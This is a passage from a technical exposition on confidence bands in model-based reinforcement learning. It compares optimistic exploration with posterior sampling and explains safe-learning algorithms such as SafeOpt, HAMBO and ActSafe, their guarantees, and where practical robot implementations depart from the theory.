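Optimistic planning accounts for only part of the gain. Without the optimistic choice of comparisons, the average fell to 69.3%, losing about half of the gain. Removing the bonus for dynamics uncertainty reduced the average to 69.8%. Removing the bonus for reward uncertainty left it at 75.5%, a difference too small to interpret with five seeds per variant.

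Nabail and colleagues also prove a regret bound. It assumes calibrated Gaussian processes for both the reward and the dynamics, but their experiments use ensembles. The usual formulas also assume noisy measurements of the reward itself, whereas a comparison only shows which of two movements has the higher total reward. The researchers acknowledge that their theory does not explicitly cover learning the reward from comparisons.

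### Planning on the mean, and posterior sampling

Greedy planning works well when the robot gets useful feedback wherever it goes. Simchowitz and Foster (2020) proved that, for linear systems with quadratic costs, greedy planning is optimal with only a little random noise added to the commands. It fails when getting information takes effort. If each movement carries an energy penalty and the robot has never seen the reward, standing still is the best plan under the mean prediction, and it produces no data that could change the plan.

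Curi and colleagues found this effect with penalties on large commands. The SOMBRL paper reproduced it with DREAMER, which failed on two tasks once such penalties were added. The version with the bonus still learned both tasks. Averaging the reward over an ensemble does not solve the problem, because one member that predicts a large reward has little effect on the average when the other four predict none.

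Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, needs no beta. It draws one function at random from the model's posterior and acts as if that function were true. In the example with options A and B, a draw for B exceeds a draw for A with probability 9%. The program would therefore try B after about 11 rounds on average, and the chance that it had not tried B after 50 rounds is below 1%.

Posterior sampling still depends on the model's uncertainty being accurate. If the model gave B a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 0.15, the probability of trying B would drop to about 1 in 10,000 per round, and the upper-limit rule with $\beta=3$ would not try B either. For a fixed function of bounded norm, Chowdhury and Gopalan prove a regret bound for posterior sampling only after multiplying the standard deviation by a factor that grows much like $\beta$.

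It is also hard to draw a whole function from most dynamics models, and following one ensemble member per episode only approximates this. The OPAX and SOMBRL experiments do not include posterior sampling, so they don't show whether it works better or worse than optimism. One of their baselines, PETS, has a step with a similar name, trajectory sampling, but it averages the reward over many models, so PETS belongs with the greedy methods.

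### Too little and too much optimism

A large beta leads to more trials of the worse option, and in the two-option example the number is easy to calculate. Suppose B's true value is 0.40 after all, A's is 0.60, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The last column shows how many trials of B it takes to bring its upper limit below 0.60 for good, if the measurements average out to the true values.

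| Beta | Upper limit of A | Upper limit of B | First choice | Trials wasted on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.55 | A | 0 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.70 | B | 1 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.85 | B | 2 |
| 8 | 0.76 | 1.60 | B | 16 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 1.90 | B | 25 |

The number of wasted trials grows roughly with the square of beta. With hundreds of options, an algorithm with a beta of 8 can use all its trials on options that it would have dropped after a few trials with a beta of 3.

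A program with too small a beta stops exploring too soon. Its trials cluster around one input while $\sigma_n$ stays large elsewhere, and the reward stops improving. The greedy racing car that stayed at its starting position is an extreme case. A successful program also ends up repeating one choice, so this pattern in a single run is not conclusive. Starting several runs from different initial data is a better test. If they settle on inputs with clearly different rewards, at least some of them stopped exploring too soon.

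If beta is too large, the program keeps returning to inputs whose measured averages are clearly below the best one. The model improves everywhere, but the reward collected during learning hardly rises. A user can check for this by counting how many recent trials went to inputs whose predicted mean was far below the highest.

Practitioners mostly choose values well below the theoretical ones. For an episode of 100 steps with four state coordinates, noise of 0.1, $\beta=5$ and rewards of at most 1, the formula for SOMBRL's bonus weight gives 15,000, while the Gaussian process experiments used a weight of 10. The comparison is rough because the reward scales differ, but no plausible rescaling would account for the gap. In theory the weight also grows with the data, but on the racing car it fell to zero after ten episodes.

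There are good reasons for this. The proofs have to hold for the worst function in the class and bound the error at every input, while a search only needs an upper limit high enough that the best input gets tried. Experiments also last only tens or hundreds of episodes, so a weight that helps only after millions is of no use.

In most of their ensemble experiments, Sukhija et al. and Nabail et al. tune the weights automatically. The tuning rule compares the current controller with a slowly updated copy, and raises a weight when the outcomes of the current controller's actions are less uncertain than those of the copy's actions. This keeps the controller searching for uncertain states without a hand-tuned schedule. But the rule relies on the model's $\sigma_n$, so it cannot correct an error that all the ensemble members share.

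## Using the confidence set to stay safe while learning

Optimistic exploration relies on the upper limit of the confidence band, and safe learning relies on the lower one. If $f^*(x)$ measures how safe a setting is and $h$ is the lowest acceptable value, a safe learner tries a setting only if

$$\mu_n(x)-\beta_n\,\sigma_n(x)\ge h .$$

This rule is pessimistic because the program acts as if the least favourable function in the plausible set were the true one.

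Let $f^*$ be the walking robot's stability margin. The robot falls over when the margin is negative, so $h=0$. At an untried setting the model has a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.15, but the true margin is $-0.05$. With $\beta=2$ the lower limit is 0.05, so the program tries the setting and the robot falls. With $\beta=3$ the lower limit is $-0.10$, so the program rejects the setting.

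The true margin lies 2.67 standard deviations below the mean, so the band contains it only if $\beta$ is at least 2.67. However, a large $\beta$ can delay the acceptance of safe settings. If the true margin were 0.35, the setting would be safe, but with $\beta=3$ the program would still reject it until trials at nearby settings had reduced the standard deviation to about 0.12.

### Why delta bounds the probability of any violation

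An all-time well-calibrated model has plausible sets that all contain $f^*$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Whenever they do, every setting that the program accepts, at any time, satisfies

$$f^*(x)\ge\mu_n(x)-\beta_n\,\sigma_n(x)\ge h .$$

A violation can therefore happen only if $f^*$ lies outside at least one of the sets, which has probability at most $\delta$.

This single $\delta$ covers one entire run on one robot, however long the run lasts and however the program chooses among the accepted settings. To keep all 1,000 robots in a fleet safe with probability 95%, each robot needs $\delta=0.00005$, which raises $\beta$ in the one-number example with 100 measurements from 4.9 to 6.4. In runs where the band fails, the argument puts no limit on the number of violations or the damage.

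### SafeOpt step by step

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, turned the pessimistic rule into SafeOpt, an algorithm that looks for the best setting while trying only safe ones. It uses a confidence band and a slope limit $L$, and treats the settings as a finite list.

1. The user supplies an initial set of safe settings. The program raises the lower limits there to at least $h$.
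2. In each round, the program computes the band and intersects it with all earlier bands.
3. It certifies every setting $x'$ for which some already certified setting $x$ has a lower limit of at least $h+L\,|x'-x|$.
4. It finds the expanders. These are certified settings whose upper limit, if it were the true value, would certify at least one new setting.
5. It finds the maximisers. These are certified settings whose upper limit is at least as high as the highest lower limit of any certified setting.
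6. Among the expanders and maximisers, it tries the setting with the widest band.

In the earlier robot example, the gain in speed must not drop below $h=-1$, $L=1$, and the possible settings are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The program has certified three of these settings so far.

| Setting | Band | Width | Expander | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 to 1.1 | 0.4 | No | Yes |
| 1 | 0.9 to 1.9 | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
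| 2 | $-0.4$ to 0.8 | 1.2 | Yes | No |

SafeOpt tries setting 2, although the bands already show that setting 1 is better. If the trial raises the lower limit at setting 2 to 0, the program can certify setting 3, which may be even better. A program that picked the certified setting with the highest upper limit would try setting 1 instead.

Sui and colleagues tested that alternative, which they called Safe-UCB, on 100 random functions with 100 starting points each. After 100 trials, it had a higher average regret than SafeOpt because it sometimes failed to expand past poor settings at the edge of the safe region. Both methods rarely tried unsafe settings, whereas ordinary GP-UCB often did. Two further tests used recorded data on film ratings and on rats' muscle responses to spinal stimulation. The results were similar, and the two safe methods very rarely violated the safety constraint.

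### What the SafeOpt theorem guarantees

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every trial SafeOpt runs is safe and, after enough trials, the setting with the highest lower limit has a value within $\epsilon$ of the best reachable setting's. A setting is reachable if SafeOpt could certify it as safe by starting from the initial set, measuring each value to within $\epsilon$, and using the settings already certified to certify others. If a safe and excellent gait lies beyond a range of settings where the robot falls, SafeOpt will not find it.

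The theorem requires the norm bound $B$, bounded noise and a correct $L$. It also requires every setting in the initial set to be safe, although the paper's problem description requires only one to be safe.

The two parts of the theorem differ greatly in practical value. Safety holds from the first trial. The number of trials needed for a good result, on the other hand, grows with

$$\frac{\beta^2\,\gamma\,(|\text{reachable set}|+1)}{\epsilon^2} .$$

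With 20 reachable settings, a noise variance of 0.1, $\epsilon=0.5$, $\beta=7.8$ and $\gamma=20$, the formula gives about 340,000 trials. Sui and colleagues' own $\beta$ has much larger constants, so their figure would be higher.

### Certifying with a slope limit or with the band

Sui and colleagues mention that a program can also certify a setting directly, by checking that the setting's lower limit is at least $h$. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) describes a version that uses only this check, because $L$ can be hard to estimate accurately. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) uses the same check to tune the controller of a small four-rotor helicopter.

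Dropping the slope limit can shrink the certified region a lot. The table shows how far from $x=0$ the program can certify settings if the robot tests $x=0$ repeatedly and its measurements average 1.0. The constants are the usual $h=-1$, $B=2$, $\delta=0.05$ and $R^2=\lambda^2=0.1$.

| Trials at $x=0$ | Lower limit at $x=0$ | Slope limit $L=1$ | Slope limit $L=2$ | Band alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
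| 1 | $-0.57$ | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 1.47 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 1.82 | 0.91 | 0.36 |

The column for $L=2$ needs no extra assumption, since $B=2$ already implies this slope limit for the robot's kernel. After ten trials, using the limit certifies twice as far as the band alone. The band is wider than necessary because the standard formula does not use the slope limit that the norm bound implies. A program that has a norm bound should therefore use both checks.

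With the band alone, repeating one setting soon stops helping, so the program has to advance by trying settings near the edge of the certified region. The quadrotor paper describes this pattern and notes that the coarse samples taken along the way also show where the best settings are likely to be.

### Bounding a controller's performance before running it

When the unknown function is the robot's dynamics, the program has to accept or reject whole controllers, and a controller's safety depends on every state it visits. HAMBO, the method of Rothfuss and colleagues, evaluates a controller using only recorded data. It uses the hallucinated controls of H-UCRL, but chooses them to make the return as low as possible. If the band contains $f^*$, some choice of these controls reproduces the true dynamics, so the lowest return over all choices cannot exceed the true return. For a safety constraint,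 the user replaces the reward with the constraint and checks whether the lowest value is acceptable.

Rothfuss and colleagues illustrate this with a point that moves in a plane from $(-2,0)$ to $(2,0)$ and must avoid a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The recorded paths pass above the disc, through $(0,1.6)$. The controller under evaluation follows straight lines through $(0,1.1)$, which cut into the disc by 0.04. In a simulation with the mean prediction, the path cleared the disc, but HAMBO's worst-case path ran into it, so the method correctly judged the controller unsafe.

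We can use the same dataset to evaluate any number of candidate controllers. The guarantee is about $f^*$, so if the band is valid, the bounds for all controllers hold at once, and picking the best of 1,000 candidates does not increase the failure probability. Once the chosen controller collects new data and the program refits the model, the guarantee has to hold at all times.

For Gaussian processes with a linear or squared exponential kernel, the bound approaches the true return at a rate of about $1/\sqrt n$, provided there is recorded data from every region the controller visits. For neural networks, Rothfuss and colleagues tried three kinds of worst case. One uses the whole band, another picks the worst network in the ensemble at every step, and the third picks one network for the whole episode. None of the bounds failed in their tests. The third gave tighter bounds than the second,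 but it has the least room for error. With an ensemble of five networks, for example, if the returns under these networks and the true return were independent draws from one distribution, the true return would be the lowest of the six one time in six.

### ActSafe

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, use the plausible set in both directions at once. Each controller $\pi$ has an expected total cost $J_c(\pi,f)$ under dynamics $f$, and this cost must not exceed a budget $d$. In its practical form, the algorithm ActSafe looks for

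$$\max_{\pi}\ \max_{f\in\mathcal{M}_n}\ \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\lVert\sigma_{n-1}(z_t)\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{f'\in\mathcal{M}_n}J_c(\pi,f')\le d .$$

The program plans visits to uncertain states using the most informative plausible dynamics $f$, but checks the cost constraint using the plausible dynamics $f'$ that give the highest cost. After a fixed number of episodes, it stops seeking uncertain states and maximises the reward under the same constraint.

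The safety proof by As and colleagues assumes Gaussian noise, dynamics with bounded norm in a known RKHS, Lipschitz dynamics and costs, and at least one controller known to be safe. It shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost stays within the budget $d$ in every episode. The actual cost of a single episode can still exceed the budget. If each collision costs 1 and $d=0.05$, up to 5% of episodes may contain a collision even when the model is right, so $\delta$ alone does not measure the risk of an accident.

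The final controller is also provably within $\epsilon$ of the best one reachable in a given number of expansions. The required number of episodes grows like $T^6/\epsilon^2$, with further factors for $\beta$ and the information gain. Doubling the episode length $T$ multiplies this number by at least 64.

The algorithm in the theorem certifies a new controller if it is similar enough to one that is already safe. This similarity measure is extremely strict. With episodes of 100 steps, costs of at most 1 per step, noise of 0.1 and Lipschitz constants of 1, two controllers whose commands differ by only 0.001 have a distance of 100.1, which is more than the largest possible episode cost of 100. The measure also averages over the true dynamics, which are unknown.

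The practical form avoids both problems by computing the worst-case cost of each controller directly. Contrary to the claim that As and colleagues use to justify it, this form may accept controllers that the original rule would reject, because a controller can have a low worst-case cost without resembling any earlier one. Safety still follows from the violation argument, but the guarantee about the final reward does not automatically carry over.

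In the experiments with Gaussian processes, ActSafe learned a pendulum and a pole-balancing task in ten episodes each without incurring any safety cost. OPAX, which ignores safety, and a version of ActSafe that planned with the mean prediction both violated the constraints. ActSafe ended with a lower reward than either.

Further tests used camera images and ensembles, with ten random seeds in the main comparison. ActSafe violated the constraints much less than three other safe-learning methods, although one of them, LAMBDA, earned slightly more reward. On three harder tasks with rare rewards, ActSafe violated the constraint once. These results exclude a warm-up of 200,000 steps, in which the program collected data without any safety requirement.

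### What other recent methods require and prove

The phrase "safe exploration" covers several different guarantees. The table compares four methods.

| Method | What the user has to supply | What stays safe |
|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, Sui and colleagues | Safe settings, norm bound, slope limit, noise bound | Every trial |
| ActSafe, As and colleagues | A safe controller, norm bound, Lipschitz constants, Gaussian noise level | The expected cost of every episode |
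| Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models* | A region the robot can stay in safely, norm bounds, Lipschitz constants, noise bound | Every step of one unbroken run |
| Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* | Safe controls, controls that allow a reset, smoothness, norm bounds | The probability of being in the safe region at each moment |

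Prajapat and colleagues avoid having to return the robot to its starting point after every episode. Each plan must satisfy the constraints and end in the safe region under every plausible model of the dynamics, and must visit an uncertain state under at least one. The real robot may miss that state because the true dynamics are unknown, but then the gap between the planned and actual paths is also informative.

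This argument works only if the target is uncertain enough to outweigh the accumulated errors. If each step can multiply an error by 1.1, then over 20 steps the two paths can drift apart by up to 57 times the error of one step. Suppose the noise is at most 0.001 and the width of the band changes by at most 0.5 per unit of distance. To be sure of measuring somewhere the band is wider than 0.001, the program then has to aim for a state where the band is at least 0.058 wide.

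Prajapat and colleagues prove that the program learns the dynamics to a chosen tolerance in finite time, though the tolerance can't be smaller than a multiple of the noise bound. Like SafeOpt, the method cannot find safe controllers that it could reach only through unsafe ones. They report fast learning with no loss of safety in tests on car racing and drone flight.

Brogat-Motte and colleagues study continuous-time systems whose random disturbances are also unknown, such as a drone in gusty wind. Their program repeats each control many times to estimate how likely the system is to be in the safe region at each moment. It then moves on to controls for which the lower limit on this probability is high enough.

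Their safety condition applies to each moment separately, which makes it weaker than it may seem. If a different 5% of runs is outside the safe region at each of 20 moments, the control is 95% safe at every moment, but every run leaves the region once. The theorem also requires a lot of data. Even for very smooth systems, halving the tolerance can multiply the number of controls by 8 and the number of runs per control by 512.

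*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* intersects its plausible sets over time and builds on a conservative controller that exists before learning starts. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a finite number of sampled dynamics instead of the whole plausible set. If 99 samples and $f^*$ are independent draws from the same distribution, a controller fixed in advance has a 1% chance of a higher cost under $f^*$ than under every sample. This chance can be larger if a planner chooses the controller for its low cost under those samples, because the controller may have a high cost under dynamics that the samples miss.

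Ganguly and colleagues add an opponent, such as a driver who may refuse to let the robot's car merge. A confidence band for the dynamics does not limit what this driver does, so a pessimistic plan has to allow for the driver's worst actions as well as the worst dynamics within the band.

### Why a wrong band does more damage here

An exploring program that overestimates a setting tries it, measures the error and lowers its estimate. In safe learning, trying an overestimated setting may cause an accident. In the example at the start, the robot's fall is how the program learns that the margin is negative.

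Searching through many settings makes this worse. Suppose 100 settings all have a true margin of $-0.05$, and the model's errors are independent and Gaussian with the correct standard deviation of 0.15. The probability that the program wrongly certifies at least one of them is 63% with $\beta=2$ and 4% with $\beta=3$. SafeOpt is then likely to try a wrongly certified setting, because it searches for settings that would extend the certified region.

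An error in the scale of the uncertainty is also more serious in safe learning. If a model gives an uncertainty of 0.015 instead of 0.15 everywhere, a program that always measures the most uncertain input still chooses the same inputs. But for $\beta=3$, the lower limit at the setting with a mean of 0.35 rises to 0.305, so the safe-learning program accepts that setting.

SafeOpt also never stops treating a setting as safe once it has certified it, because it intersects each confidence band with the earlier ones. If $\beta$ is too small, one measurement that is too high by chance can permanently raise a lower limit above the true value, and the slope rule then spreads the error to neighbouring settings. A program with a hand-set $\beta$ should therefore use only its latest band to certify settings.

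HAMBO trains a neural network to find the worst plausible outcome, but the training is not guaranteed to find it. If it doesn't, the reported number may not be a lower bound. ActSafe's worst-case cost has the same weakness. When an optimistic planner misses the best plausible outcome, the program explores less well.

### Where the practical versions leave the theorem

The implementations do not meet the conditions required by the argument about safety violations. Most SafeOpt programs use a hand-set $\beta$. HAMBO applies a recalibration factor to its networks, but the HAMBO paper says this does not establish calibration.

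When working from images, ActSafe uses the ensemble members themselves as the plausible set. The true dynamics are almost certainly not among them, so the premise of the violation argument is false. ActSafe can still behave safely if, for the controllers it uses, the true cost lies between the members' lowest and highest predictions. The low number of violations suggests that it often does.

The warm-up, 200,000 steps without a safety requirement, is another departure. As and colleagues argue, correctly, that a network with random initial weights can't be safe without prior knowledge. They add that a robot could collect the early data under supervision. They put the warm-up at less than 5% of all the data, so the runs last more than 4 million steps. The warm-up is harmless in simulation, but on hardware it would be the most dangerous part of learning, and someone would have to make it safe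 by other means.

### The assumption that nobody can verify

All these guarantees rest on constants that no finite set of trials can confirm, and a smaller $\delta$ does not solve this problem. If the assumptions are false with probability $p$, the probability of a violation is at most $p+\delta$. For an engineer who is 90% sure of the constants, reducing $\delta$ from 0.05 to 0.001 lowers this bound only from 15% to 10.1%. More effort should therefore go into reducing $p$, or into limiting the damage when the assumptions fail.

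**Fallback controllers** limit the damage. Fiedler and colleagues mention versions of SafeOpt that switch to a backup controller during a trial. A backup helps only if the program calls it in time and from a state where it works. Both the backup and the rule that triggers it should rely as little as possible on the learned model, because a switching rule based on the same confidence band fails when the band does. For example, a robot that moves at 1 metre per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 0.25 metres to stop. A distance sensor that triggers the brakes at 0.5 metres works whatever the model predicts, and the robot still stops just in time if a slippery floor halves the braking.

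Conservative constants reduce $p$, but some restrict exploration more than others. In the robot example with $L=1$, doubling $B$ from 2 to 4 means that one trial at $x=0$ certifies nothing new. A second trial there certifies settings up to 0.42 away, almost as far as one trial did with $B=2$. More trials at $x=0$ gradually remove the effect of a larger $B$, but doubling $L$ halves the certified distance however many trials the robot makes there. It therefore makes sense to choose a generous $B$ and put the engineering effort into finding a good value of $L$. Even $B$ should not be too generous, since in Fiedler and colleagues' tests, setting it to the true norm already kept 30% of runs from starting.

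**Monitoring** means checking for signs that an assumption is false. The program can stop when a measurement falls clearly below the lower limit at the setting it has just tried. With the robot's noise, an alarm threshold of 1.36 below the limit keeps the probability of any false alarm in 100 trials under 1%, but the robot may already have fallen by the time a measurement is that low. A threshold of 0.63 triggers the alarm sooner and causes about two false alarms per 100 trials at worst if the noise is Gaussian. That is worthwhile when an alarm only means a pause and an inspection.

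Monitoring works best where safety declines gradually, because a poor measurement then comes before an accident. If the safety margin drops suddenly between two settings, an accident may come without warning, and only a fallback or a physical limit on the damage can help.

Whether to use these methods at all should also depend on how much harm a failure would do. Fiedler and colleagues point out that SafeOpt is a poor choice when a crash only means an unsuccessful trial. A method that tolerates a few crashes can then explore more freely and may find a better controller.
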